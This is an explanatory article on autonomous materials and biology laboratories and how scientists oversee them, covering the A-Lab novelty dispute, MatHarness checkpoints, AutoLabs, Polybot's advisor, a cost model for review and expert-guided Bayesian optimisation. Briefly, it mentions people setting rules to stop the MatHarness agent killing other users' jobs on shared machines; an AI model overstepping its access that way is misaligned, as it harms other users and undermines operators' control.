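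Leeman and colleagues argue that the A-Lab paper only looked for confirmation of its claims. It showed that the target could fit the pattern but didn't adequately test whether known compounds could fit it too. If the new ordered compound and the known disordered one have nearly the same pattern, both will fit, so a good fit is hardly evidence for one over the other. A test that could falsify the claim would also try to fit the pattern with leftover starting materials, simpler compounds of the same elements and disordered versions of the target, and would accept the target only if none of these fit equally well. The A-Lab's neural network could choose from known compounds, so the process included some of this testing, but not enough to catch these cases.

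The critics worked with poor data, reconstructing the measured patterns from the published figures, and they say their own fits could be improved. For many compounds, they suggested possible matches without a full refinement. A lack of evidence for order doesn't prove disorder, and the critics accept that someone may yet make the ordered compounds. Still, the A-Lab team had to show that the compounds were new, so the critique succeeds even where the critics can't say exactly what a sample contained.

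### One compound: Mg₃NiO₄

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock salt structure, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate. They can mix in any proportion, with magnesium and nickel scattered at random over the metal sites. The Materials Project predicts an ordered version with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, and this was the A-Lab's target.

The two versions should have different diffraction patterns. In the ordered crystal, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition. At a $2\theta$ of about 21.1°, the waves from neighboring layers arrive exactly out of step and cancel completely if the layers are identical, so only the ordered crystal should show a peak there.

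The measured pattern lacks the peak that the predicted ordered compound would produce, so the sample was not that compound. The metals are also disordered in the structure file that the A-Lab team published with the fit, although the team claimed the ordered structure in its paper.

The size of the repeating unit gives a second clue. In a random mixture it varies roughly in a straight line between the values for the pure oxides, 4.2140 ångströms for magnesium oxide and 4.1718 for nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The A-Lab team's file gives 4.2031, so the share of magnesium among the metal atoms is about

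$$x = \frac{4.2031 - 4.1718}{4.2140 - 4.1718} \approx 0.74$$

The recipe called for 0.75. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixture of the two oxides. In the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1992 paper that reports the same composition with disordered metals.

### The 2026 correction

In an *Author Correction* published by *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". They say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and with an abstract that reported "41 novel compounds". The corrected title replaces "novel" with "inorganic".

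The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, so it wasn't new to the platform either. This left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After refining all the patterns by hand, they reclassified four of the 40 as inconclusive because known compounds could explain the peaks. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. (The 36 remaining successes are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted, which included the two compounds made by hand and left out seven that made up less than half of their samples.)

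The re-analysis was more demanding than the original and much closer to the kind of test the critics had asked for. The researchers looked for known compounds that could explain each pattern and compared the fits, and reviewers checked the work. The researchers report that in all 36 cases, only a fit that includes the target is satisfactory.

However, a disordered version of the target still counts as the target, so for most of the compounds in the critics' largest group, the main rival explanation also counts as a success. This is why one side can report 36 successes and the other no discoveries without directly contradicting each other. In those 36 cases, the A-Lab made a material with roughly the intended composition and framework of atoms. The figure doesn't show that the atoms were ordered as predicted, that the material was new, or that the samples were pure, and the corrected paper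 says that many contain prominent by-products. The critics do not appear to have replied in print to the correction.

The corrected supplement also lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 targets. Of these, 38 were classed as made or inconclusive, counting the two made by hand, compared with only four of the 13 targets without an earlier report. The second group is small and some of the listed matches are loose, but the pattern makes sense because the A-Lab took its first recipes from published work, and these succeeded more often when the published compound was similar to the target. The 63% is probably too high for truly unexplored compounds.

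The summary line of the corrected paper on PubMed Central, a public archive, still gives the old figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, and so does *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review of the field.

### What went wrong in the failed syntheses

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and only 30% of them produced their targets. Literature-based recipes produced 30 of the 36 targets that were successfully made, and active learning produced the other six. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear correlation between a target's stability, as estimated from its calculated energy, and whether it was made, although all the targets were on or near the hull to begin with.

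They give these reasons for the 17 failures:

| Suspected cause | Targets |
|---|---|
| Slow reactions | 11 |
| An ingredient evaporated | 1 |
| The product melted and cooled to a glass | 1 |
| Errors in the calculated stability | 3 |
| A more stable combination of compounds was available | 1 |

The staff retried all 11 slow reactions by hand. They reground and reheated five samples and repeated the other six syntheses at a higher temperature. Each method produced one more target, Mg₃NiO₄ by regrinding and Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ by extra heat, which raises the success rate to 67%. The other nine attempts made no obvious difference, so slow reactions remain only a plausible explanation for those failures. In at least one case, Na₃V₃Cr₂O₁₂, the recipe was probably the problem, since chemists had reported making the compound in 1975.

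The three errors in calculated stability came from DFT and misdirected the whole pipeline. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ gave LaMnO₃ instead. DFT places LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, yet laboratories make it routinely. If its calculated energy were as low as experiments suggest, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be on the hull, and there would have been less reason to try it. Szymanski and colleagues calculate that leaving out the three doubtful targets would raise the success rate to 70%. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging the A-Lab's ability to make things, but a judgment of the whole pipeline should include them because nobody had identified them as doubtful beforehand.

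Misread patterns can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab stops work on a target once it records a success, and it keeps a database of observed reactions to skip recipes with predictable results. The corrected database still includes a reaction that forms KMn₃O₆. Leeman and colleagues think this product was more likely one or more known layered compounds of potassium, manganese and oxygen. If they are right, the database contains a false reaction, and repeating the analysis with the same software might not reveal the error.

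### What a reviewer could have caught

Some of the errors were visible in the data that the A-Lab already had, while other questions needed a new measurement.

| Target | What would settle the question | Was it in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂ | A strong peak at 17.9° if nickel and antimony are ordered | Yes, and the strong peak is absent |
| Ba₂ZrSnO₆ | An explanation for several peaks that the published fit misses | Yes, two starting materials and two known compounds account for them |
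| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | A peak at 9.3° if magnesium and copper are ordered | No, the scan started at 10° |
| CaNi(PO₃)₄ | Evidence that calcium entered the crystal | No, Ni₂(PO₃)₄ has almost the same pattern |
| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | Evidence that tin and antimony are ordered | No, the two elements scatter X-rays almost equally |

The missing measurements vary in difficulty. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, a scan starting at a slightly lower angle might have been enough. CaNi(PO₃)₄ requires chemical analysis, very careful measurement of peak heights, or neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Chemical analysis usually gives only the average composition of a sample, so in a mixture it may not show which compound contains which element, and it can't show whether the atoms are ordered.

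The critics classified 22 of the 36 compounds as having a poor fit, a substituted structure or an earlier report of the same compound. A reviewer could have found all of these problems in the published files or the literature. For another 13, the only problem was that the claimed ordering of atoms was unproven. X-ray data could not settle some of these cases, but a reviewer could still have looked up the known disordered version and rejected the claim of novelty as unsupported. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, but a reviewer checking one pattern for each claimed success would have had a manageable two or three a day to examine.

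## At which points can a scientist step in, and when is it worth the cost?

Checking each claimed success, as a reviewer at the A-Lab could have done, catches errors only after the laboratory has done the work. A scientist can also step in earlier, while the plan can still be changed. The four main designs differ most in what happens if the scientist does nothing.

| Design | What the person sees | What they can change | If they do nothing |
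|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at fixed checkpoints | A proposal and a summary of the evidence | The next step | The process waits |
| Pause triggered by uncertainty | A question about one doubtful point | The answer the software will work from | The process waits, or the software guesses |
| Alert when progress stalls | Trends in the results, perhaps with a suggested change | The search strategy or its limits | The current strategy continues |
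| Audit afterwards | The finished result and the records behind it | The conclusion, and how the next run works | The result stands |

Many systems combine several of these.

### Fixed checkpoints in MatHarness

MatHarness is a research agent for computational materials science, built at the company Prentis AI. Given a research question, it plans the study, runs the calculations and writes a paper. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on copper-zinc catalysts, which industry uses to make methanol. They asked whether the molecules that form during the reaction draw zinc to the catalyst's surface or push it inside. The run took about two weeks, used roughly 970 hours of GPU time, and involved 13,679 tool calls and 16 human interventions.

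At a checkpoint, the person gets a structured summary and can approve the proposal, reject it or add a written instruction. People can't edit files directly or give instructions off the record, so the log contains every intervention. Nine of the 16 were approvals:

| Stage | What people approved |
|---|---|
| Planning | The research proposal and the plan for carrying it out |
| Numerical settings | One standard of accuracy for every crystal face |
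| Surrogate screening | Spending the DFT budget on the surrogate's top-ranked cases; testing the surrogate against DFT; using it only for ranking after it failed the test |
| DFT | Accepting calculations that had levelled off without fully converging; extending the study to zinc-rich alloys |
| Analysis | Moving computing time to a check on one surprising result |
| Writing | The final set of claims |

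Most of these points come just before the system uses a lot of computing time or relies on a result for later work, which seems right. The test of the surrogate was especially useful because the surrogate had suggested that most of the molecules have little effect on the zinc, but DFT showed that the molecule pushes the zinc inward in 14 of the 17 cases in the final set.

MatHarness drafted a paper whose main claim was that formate, one of the molecules in the reaction, draws zinc outward on one crystal face and pushes it inward on another. A separate "Auditor" agent pointed out that the two calculations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. A person decided that a proper comparison was worth the computing time and approved taking that time from a less important calculation. The comparison showed that sparse formate drew zinc outward on both faces, so the original claim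 was wrong.

The list of nine approvals records no refusals, but it doesn't show whether the proposals were all good or people approved them too easily. In one case, a person relaxed a standard by agreeing to keep 29 of the 50 main DFT calculations as best efforts, although they did not meet the strict test for convergence. Fei and colleagues limit their claims accordingly.

### Questions and self-checks in AutoLabs

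If the software pauses only when it is uncertain, people don't have to approve routine steps. AutoLabs, a set of language-model agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), works partly this way. It turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses and mixes chemicals. Without AutoLabs, preparing those instructions can take weeks of discussion between a scientist who knows the chemistry and an engineer who knows the robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

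The system's preprint, *AutoLabs* (2025), describes one agent that asks the user about anything ambiguous and others that calculate quantities, assign chemicals to vials and add steps such as heating. The system then checks the finished protocol in one of two ways. A guided check looks for common mistakes, such as using the wrong set of vials, one at a time. In an unguided check, a model rereads the whole protocol and conversation up to five times, looking for any error. The user then chooses hardware options such as pipette tip size, and ordinary code writes the robot's file.

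*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya et al., 2026) compared its system's protocols for five experiments with protocols written by experts. Guided checks improved the choice of steps. Unguided checks reduced errors in chemical amounts by 37% in one version of the system and by more than half in the others, though some of that gain probably came from the stronger model that did the checking. The unguided checks also tended to split one addition of water into several.

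To test whether people helped, the team then had three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answer the system's questions. They were told not to correct its mistakes. For the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting protocols were worse than when a script answered every question with "Please use your best judgment and proceed". Pausing to ask a person can therefore do harm if that person doesn't know the answer.

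One systems engineer who knew the robot well was allowed to correct mistakes, and improved the results of most experiments. But the engineer missed an omitted stirring command, caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates, and an unnecessary delay. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *Inside AutoLabs*, the delay disabled a timed experiment. Panapitiya and colleagues think that people concentrating on which chemicals go where can easily miss such details. They suggest leaving the strategy to the expert and the procedural details to strict automatic checks. This is sensible, although the evidence comes from only one expert.

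The software also has to detect its own uncertainty. In one experiment, an agent looked up the concentration of "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", got the wrong value and carried on. The experiment's description was clear on this point, so the agent had no obvious reason to ask. These tests used GPT-4o and o3-mini. Current models are far better and probably make fewer such mistakes. Evidence from real hardware is also limited, since Rock-Torcivia reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments.

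### The advisor on Polybot

An alert suits a search that is running smoothly but no longer making progress. Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, added one to Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. Polybot was looking for the best way to deposit a polymer that conducts both electrons and ions. It coated surfaces with the polymer, made transistors from them and measured a combined score for how well the material moves charge and how much it stores. An algorithm then chose the next conditions, such as the temperature and speed of deposition. The study tested 64 of more than 4,300 possible combinations.

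A second algorithm, the "AI advisor", monitored the first. It tracked whether the results were still improving, compared the performance of different algorithms, and sent the trends to the scientists through a live feed, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *“AI adviser” accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*. After 12 trials the gains had stalled. The advisor suggested a different algorithm, and the scientists switched to it. They also widened the range of deposition speeds that Polybot could try, because the advisor had found that deposition speed contributed most to the improvement.

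The scientists still had to interpret the stall. A search can stall because it has already found the best conditions, because the algorithm is choosing badly, or because the best conditions lie outside the permitted range. The first is a reason to end the search, the second to change the algorithm, and the third to widen the range. After only 12 trials, the apparent stall could also have been partly noise.

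The University of Chicago's account, Dailing's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, reports a 150% increase in performance. That figure compares the best result with spin-coating, a standard method in which a spinning surface spreads the solution, not with Polybot running without the advisor. The best result was about 30% higher than the first algorithm's best. If spin-coating scores 100, the final result is 250 and the first algorithm's best is about 190, so by this estimate more than half of the improvement came before anyone intervened.

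The remaining gain still looks worthwhile, because Dai and colleagues found that performance kept falling without the switch. But a single campaign can't separate the gain from the new algorithm from the gain due to the wider range of speeds. Nor can it show whether the scientists' decision added anything, since software could have made the suggested switch automatically.

Chan told Dailing that information mostly flows one way, from the advisor to people who then "take optional actions". If nobody responds, the robot presumably keeps working with the failing strategy and wastes experiments. Inattention at a fixed checkpoint wastes time instead.

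### Audit afterwards

An audit doesn't delay the run, and the auditor can take as long as necessary. Audits can also involve people with no stake in the result, like the A-Lab's outside critics. But by the time an audit starts, the laboratory has paid for the experiments and may have used a false result to choose the next ones. The A-Lab's published claims went uncorrected for more than two years.

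Auditors also need good records, which the A-Lab's critics lacked. MatHarness makes an audit easier by linking each of its three final claims to the supporting calculations and the checks those calculations passed. Fei and colleagues report that experts in the field verified the main claims of the paper MatHarness wrote.

### When does a review pay for itself?

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it causes. Consider a reviewer who can either pass or reject a candidate. The review pays when

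$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,V$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the candidate is bad, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, and $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it. The cost of the review, including idle equipment time, is $c$, while $f$ is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good candidate and $V$ is the value of a good candidate.

Suppose that following up a bad candidate wastes 2,000, a good one is worth 3,000 and a review costs 100. The reviewer catches 60% of the bad candidates and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If 40% of candidates are bad, a review saves 480 on average and costs 280, so it pays. If only 10% are bad, it saves 120 and costs 370. Solving for $p$ gives the point at which the two sides are equal:

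$$p^* = \frac{c + fV}{dL + fV} = \frac{100 + 300}{1200 + 300} \approx 0.27$$

In this example, the reviewer's mistakes matter more than the reviewer's time. When 10% of candidates are bad, review would do more harm than good even if the reviewer's time were free, because wrongly rejecting good candidates would lose 270 on average and catching bad ones would save only 120.

Sending doubtful candidates for another test instead of rejecting them makes review much cheaper. If the extra test costs 200 and is always right, then at $p = 0.1$ the reviewer costs 100 and the extra tests cost 30 on average, for a total of 130, which is close to the 120 saved.

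A checkpoint can be justified even when mistakes are rare, if they are expensive enough. If a bad candidate would damage a robot and cost 10,000, review is worthwhile even at $p = 0.1$, by 600 to 370. For the same reason, checkpoints make sense before large commitments of money or computing time, as in MatHarness. As models improve and $p$ falls, routine approvals become harder to justify, but approving expensive or irreversible steps may remain worthwhile.

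The other designs fit the same rule. A pause triggered by uncertainty applies the rule to each case separately, and with the numbers above, the software should ask for help whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake at more than 27%. This works only if its estimates are realistic, and the ammonia error shows how a mistake can go unnoticed. A stall alert treats disappointing results as a sign that $p$ has risen. In an audit, $L$ no longer includes the experiments already done, but it does include any later work that would build on a false claim.

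The rule is hard to apply because teams seldom know $d$ and $f$. They could estimate both by planting known mistakes among the cases for review. Fei and colleagues did this on a small scale with MatHarness's automated audit, which caught all four planted flaws and passed all four valid cases. With only four flaws, though, a checker that catches half of all flaws would still catch all four one time in 16. Experiments with research agents have started to measure how different kinds of human intervention affect the results.

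The rule also leaves out steering. When the Polybot scientists widened the range of speeds, they made better candidates possible rather than rejecting one. Some search algorithms can use that kind of expert judgement directly.

### The work that people still do

Laboratories described as autonomous can still depend on people before, during and after a run. On Polybot, people loaded the surfaces in advance and made the devices for follow-up studies by hand. At the A-Lab, people chose the final targets and retried some failures by hand. Big Kahuna has a systems engineer who operates it, programs it and trains other users, and in AutoLabs, people review each protocol before the robot starts. *AgentChemist* (2026) reports that its robotic platform, tested on titration and weighing, ran continuously for up to eight hours without human intervention. That is a useful measure of reliability, but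 it covers only one working day and leaves out preparation.

Purely computational pipelines need repairs too. Three of the human interventions in MatHarness were technical. People decided which processors should run which DFT calculations, set rules to stop the agent from killing other jobs on shared machines, and fixed a calculation that kept restarting from a damaged file. That calculation kept its processor busy, so a monitor that checked only for idle processors would not have detected the problem.

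People also choose the goals, and they can steer a run heavily before it begins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. The company's researchers picked the targets, including two recent ones for which Claude could not draw on recorded successes, and wrote the instructions. Human involvement after that was minimal. But the instructions ran to roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Counting only the interventions during the run would leave out nearly all of that guidance.

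### How far did people guide Anthropic's CRISPR-like finding?

The amount of human guidance became a subject of public dispute in September 2026. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is associated with repeated DNA sequences, similar to the repeats in bacteria that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

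About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), they found a previously uncatalogued pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. In Anthropic's laboratory, agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them by experiment. Some biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what the system does. Its function was still unknown at the time of the announcement, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*.

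Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection. His team had already found the pattern and had shared its unpublished research with Claude while using it for work. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

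Two groups can easily find the same pattern independently, so the overlap alone doesn't show that anything improper happened. It also doesn't show how much the agents did by themselves. "High-level direction" could mean asking for anything unusual in a large database, or naming a family of enzymes and suggesting that the agents look for repeats nearby, which would give them a large part of the idea. People could also have chosen the one promising pattern from a long list of odd ones.

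The full instructions and a record of who selected the pattern would largely settle this. Determining whether information from the Copenhagen team had reached the model would require separate evidence about its training data and the other material the agents could access. Only experiments can establish what the enzyme system does.

### Why papers should report each intervention

A list of interventions lets readers judge which results came from the software. The unusually detailed list for MatHarness changes how some of the paper's other claims look. In the main text, Fei and colleagues describe the endlessly restarting calculation as a failure that MatHarness traced and repaired, but they list the repair as a human correction and mention a "one-time human diagnosis" in an appendix. They also present a change in the research goal as the system adapting to evidence, but list both of the run's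 goal changes as human steering. The system may well have proposed these changes, and by the paper's count it recovered automatically from at least four other problems. Still, someone who read only the abstract would probably give the software too much credit.

Small technical rules can also matter. A person told MatHarness to discard any result in which a molecule changed zinc's preference for the surface by more than 0.5 eV, reasoning that the surface had probably rearranged itself. This rule removed eight results, but the later formate comparison includes a value of −0.65 eV, which presumably would have failed the same test. Without the list, readers would not know that a person set the cutoff, or think to ask why it was not applied here.

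Fei and colleagues classify four of the 16 interventions as one-time technical fixes, which they turned into reusable instructions for the agent, and the other 12 as decisions that every new run would need. They expect the effort spent on one-time fixes to shrink towards zero as the system is reused. None of the four problems came back during this run, but one run on one material is weak evidence about the next project.

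Papers should therefore report more than a total. For each intervention, they should state when it happened, what the person knew and saw, whether the software had asked for help or made a suggestion, and what changed as a result. They should also include the starting instructions, physical work such as loading and repairs, and any choice of which results to pursue. Another laboratory would need this information to repeat the study. If papers also recorded the time people spent and the proposals they rejected, including rejections that later proved mistaken, other teams could start to estimate $c$, $d$ and $f$ from real cases.

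## How can a search algorithm use a scientist's judgement?

The scientists on Polybot steered the search by changing its settings when they widened the range of deposition speeds. Other methods include the scientist's judgement in the calculation that picks each experiment. Most of them extend *Bayesian optimisation*, a form of active learning that searches for the best candidate using a model that estimates the uncertainty in its predictions.

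### How Bayesian optimisation works

The search starts from a few measurements, often of random candidates, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. This is usually a Gaussian process, which gives every untested candidate a predicted value $m$ and an uncertainty $s$. The uncertainty is small close to tested candidates and grows with distance from them.
2. Score every untested candidate with an *acquisition function*, a formula for how useful it would be to test that candidate next.
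3. Test the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. It calculates how far a candidate would beat the best result so far, on average, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

$$\text{EI} = (m - f^*)\,\Phi(Z) + s\,\varphi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{m - f^*}{s}$$

Here $f^*$ is the best result so far, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. A recipe with a predicted yield of 62% and an uncertainty of 2 points has an expected improvement of 2.2 points, while a recipe with a predicted yield of 55% and an uncertainty of 15 points has an expected improvement of 3.8 points. The algorithm therefore tests the second recipe, which will probably yield less than the first but could yield much more.

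Search algorithms work well in many laboratories without expert advice. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a search through 720 battery electrolytes that combined various salts, solvents and additives. After three rounds, the average lifetime of the test cells had roughly tripled.

But a standard search begins with no opinion about where the best candidate is, and a chemist often has one. That opinion is most valuable at the start, when the surrogate has little data. Scientists can supply their judgement in several forms:

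| What the scientist supplies | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A *prior*, meaning a belief about where the best candidate lies | The score of each untested candidate |
| A boundary or region drawn on a map | Which materials the model treats as alike, or where it looks next |
| Acceptance or rejection of a proposed experiment | Whether the experiment goes ahead |
| Votes on results | What counts as a good result |
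| Choices between pairs of results or candidates | What counts as good, including trade-offs between properties |

### A prior that fades

Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, multiply the acquisition function by the expert's prior:

$$\alpha(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the ordinary score of candidate $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is high where the expert expects to find the best candidate. The weight $\beta$ reflects the expert's confidence, and $n$ is the number of experiments, including the one the algorithm is about to choose. As $n$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the prior's factor approaches 1 and the search becomes an ordinary one.

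In an invented example, a chemist has 50 experiments to find the best furnace temperature. The chemist believes the best recipe is nine times as likely to be at a low temperature as at a high one, but it is actually at a high one. Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the total number of experiments, which is 5 here. Only the ratio between the priors matters, so we can multiply the low-temperature score by $9^{5/n}$ and leave the high-temperature score unchanged. Both ranges start with an expected improvement of 4, and the low range's expected improvement falls as experiments there give poor results.

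| Experiment | Expected improvement, low range | Prior's factor | Weighted score, low range | Score, high range | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 59,049 | 236,196 | 4.0 | Low |
| 5 | 2.0 | 9 | 18 | 4.0 | Low |
| 9 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Low |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | High |

Without the prior, the algorithm would have tried the high range as soon as the low range's score dropped below 4, probably at the second experiment. The wrong prior therefore wasted about eight of the 50 experiments. By the last experiment, the prior's factor was only 1.25. If the chemist had given odds of 99 to 1, the prior would have outweighed a fourfold advantage for the high range until the 17th experiment.

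Hvarfner and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. With expected improvement, the worst-case gap between the best result found and the true optimum is at most

$$\left(\frac{\max \pi}{\min \pi}\right)^{\beta/n}$$

times the gap for a search without the prior. In the example, this limit is the same as the prior's factor, so it is 9 at the fifth experiment and 1.25 at the fiftieth. The guarantee is therefore weak early on, when a wrong prior does most of its harm. It also requires the prior to be above zero everywhere. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a candidate with a prior of zero stays excluded however much evidence accumulates, as it would under a hard limit on the search space.

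In tests, πBO recovered from wrong priors about as well as the theory suggests. Hvarfner and colleagues put a narrow prior in the worst part of the search space for three simulated problems, and after 100 rounds the search had roughly caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Good priors helped a great deal. On one image-classification task, πBO did better after four rounds than the ordinary method after 50. But the prior for that task came from published default settings that other developers had already tuned, and few scientists looking for a new material start with a prior that good.

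A newer method, *HapBO* (2026), lets the expert describe their belief in ordinary language. On four synthetic test functions, its advantage over methods without a prior shrank as the prior got worse. On a set of machine-learning problems, when the description pointed to the worst settings, the search did worse at first, but its results then improved towards those of the best methods without a prior.

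*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) argues that weighting the score doesn't guarantee experts a say in which candidates the algorithm tests. Experts also usually state their prior only once, before the search begins. Other methods let them contribute during the search, after they have seen some results.

### Drawing on a phase map

A phase map shows which crystal structures form at which compositions. Adams, McDannald and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping*, let a scientist draw directly on such a map while the algorithm is still building it. The goal is to learn the whole map with few X-ray measurements, rather than to find one best material, so the algorithm measures the composition whose phase is most uncertain, usually near a boundary between phases.

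The scientist can pause the search and draw a likely boundary, or outline a region that probably contains a single phase. A Gaussian process predicts similar results for similar materials, so the software adds the drawing to its measure of similarity:

$$K = \beta_x\,k(x_i, x_j) + \beta_v\,g(i, j)$$

The term $k$ is large when two compositions are close together, and $g$ is 1 if both are on the same side of the drawn line and 0 otherwise. The ratio of $\beta_v$ to $\beta_x$ represents the scientist's confidence, and Adams and colleagues set the two equal. The scientist can also mark a region of interest, which in their demonstration confined the next measurement to that region.

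Adams and colleagues tested the software in a simulation that replayed existing X-ray data on alloys of iron, gallium and palladium. They ran 500 trials with a drawing and 500 without. In each trial, the software got data for five random compositions and predicted the map. They scored each prediction with the Fowlkes-Mallows index, which checks whether pairs of materials in the same phase are grouped together and equals 1 for a perfect match.

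| Input | Median index | Chance of beating a trial without input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | – |
| Boundary | 0.53 | 43% |
| Region | 0.56 | 59% |

The last column follows from the test statistics in the paper. Both differences are statistically significant, but drawing a boundary made the map slightly worse, possibly because the formula treats all materials on one side of the line as more alike, even when that side contains several phases. An outlined region is safer because it contains only one phase.

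The gain from outlining a region is small, even under favourable test conditions. Adams and colleagues used the same drawing in every trial and made it resemble the known map, which a scientist exploring a new system could not do. They also scored the map at only one early point, so the test doesn't show how many measurements the drawing would save. They note that its effect shrinks as data accumulate. They claimed "a significant improvement" in the preprint's abstract, but only "an improvement" in the abstract of the version published under the same title in *Matter* (Adams, McDannald and colleagues, 2024).

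A wrong drawing could also be hard to correct. Outlining a region makes the model more certain about the materials inside it, so the algorithm is less likely to measure them. If the scientist has wrongly grouped two phases together, the algorithm will tend to skip the measurements that would reveal the mistake.

### Editing the list of targets in SARA-H

In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) asked less of the scientist and ran real experiments. Their system, SARA-H, searches for ways to make particular crystal phases in thin films of metal oxide. A laser heats a narrow stripe of the film, which then cools very quickly. This can preserve phases that would otherwise transform. The stripe is hottest along its centre, so one pass tests a range of temperatures. Software then identifies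 the phases from X-ray patterns taken across the stripe.

The scientist supplies and edits a list of target phases. In each round, the algorithm takes the next phase on the list and uses a version of expected improvement to choose the composition, temperature and heating time most likely to produce more of it. With a shorter list, the algorithm targets each remaining phase more often.

Chang and colleagues began their search of oxides of bismuth and titanium with 12 phases. After 45 rounds they inspected the map and removed phases that seemed impossible to make by this method. They ran 25 more rounds, then kept only three phases for the last 50. The search targeted each phase about four times in the first 45 rounds and each of the final three about 17 times in the last 50.

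The search mapped the conditions that produce anatase containing bismuth. Anatase is a form of titanium dioxide that speeds up chemical reactions in light, but it tends to change into a less useful form called rutile. Chang and colleagues report the first experimental evidence that bismuth hinders this change. But they did not repeat the search with an unedited list, so nobody knows how many of the 120 rounds the scientists' judgement saved.

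The numerical gains come from a separate, synthetic benchmark with four decoy phases and eight modelled on the real data. Choosing experiments with SARA-H's methods was two to five times faster than choosing them at random. All the strategies compared were automatic, although according to the abstract the benchmarks show the value of human input. One strategy cycled through all 12 phases and another pursued a single phase from the start. Chang and colleagues expect a human-edited list to perform between these two.

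This is reasonable if the scientist keeps the right phases. A scientist who deletes a phase that could have formed might do worse than the automatic cycle, and the benchmark does not cover this case. In the real search, scientists can put a phase back on the list, which gives some protection. Chang and colleagues also later searched the X-ray patterns from every stripe for Bi₁₂TiO₂₀, which the standard phase diagram had led them to expect, and found no sign of it.

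SARA-H also learned the map of pure bismuth oxide in about 50 rounds, while an earlier version of the system needed more than 70. But nobody edited the list during that search. The improvement came from using X-ray patterns instead of optical measurements, and from searching for phases instead of the boundaries between them.

### Voting on microscope data

A scientist can sometimes recognise an interesting result without being able to define it in advance. In *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system*, Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system for this situation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their microscope applies a changing voltage to one spot on a film and records how the film deforms, producing a loop-shaped curve that varies from spot to spot.

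The user rates each curve as bad (0), good (1) or very good (2), and the software averages the curves rated good or very good into a target curve, giving more weight to better ratings. The user can also set how strongly a new curve changes the target, from 0 to 1. For example, if the target so far rests on one "good" curve, and the user rates the next one "very good" with a strength of 0.5, the new curve makes up two thirds of the target. Bayesian optimisation then looks for spots whose curves resemble the target. Once the user is satisfied with the target, the search continues automatically.

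After trials on recorded data, Biswas and colleagues used the system on a working microscope to find symmetrical loops in a film of lead titanate. The run took less than 30 minutes because it measured only 110 of 16,384 points; measuring all of them would have taken 15 to 24 hours. A search with a fixed target would have saved as much time, but the votes also let the user decide what to look for after seeing some curves. The resulting map suggests that the symmetry of the loops depends more on defects below the surface than on the pattern visible in the microscope image.

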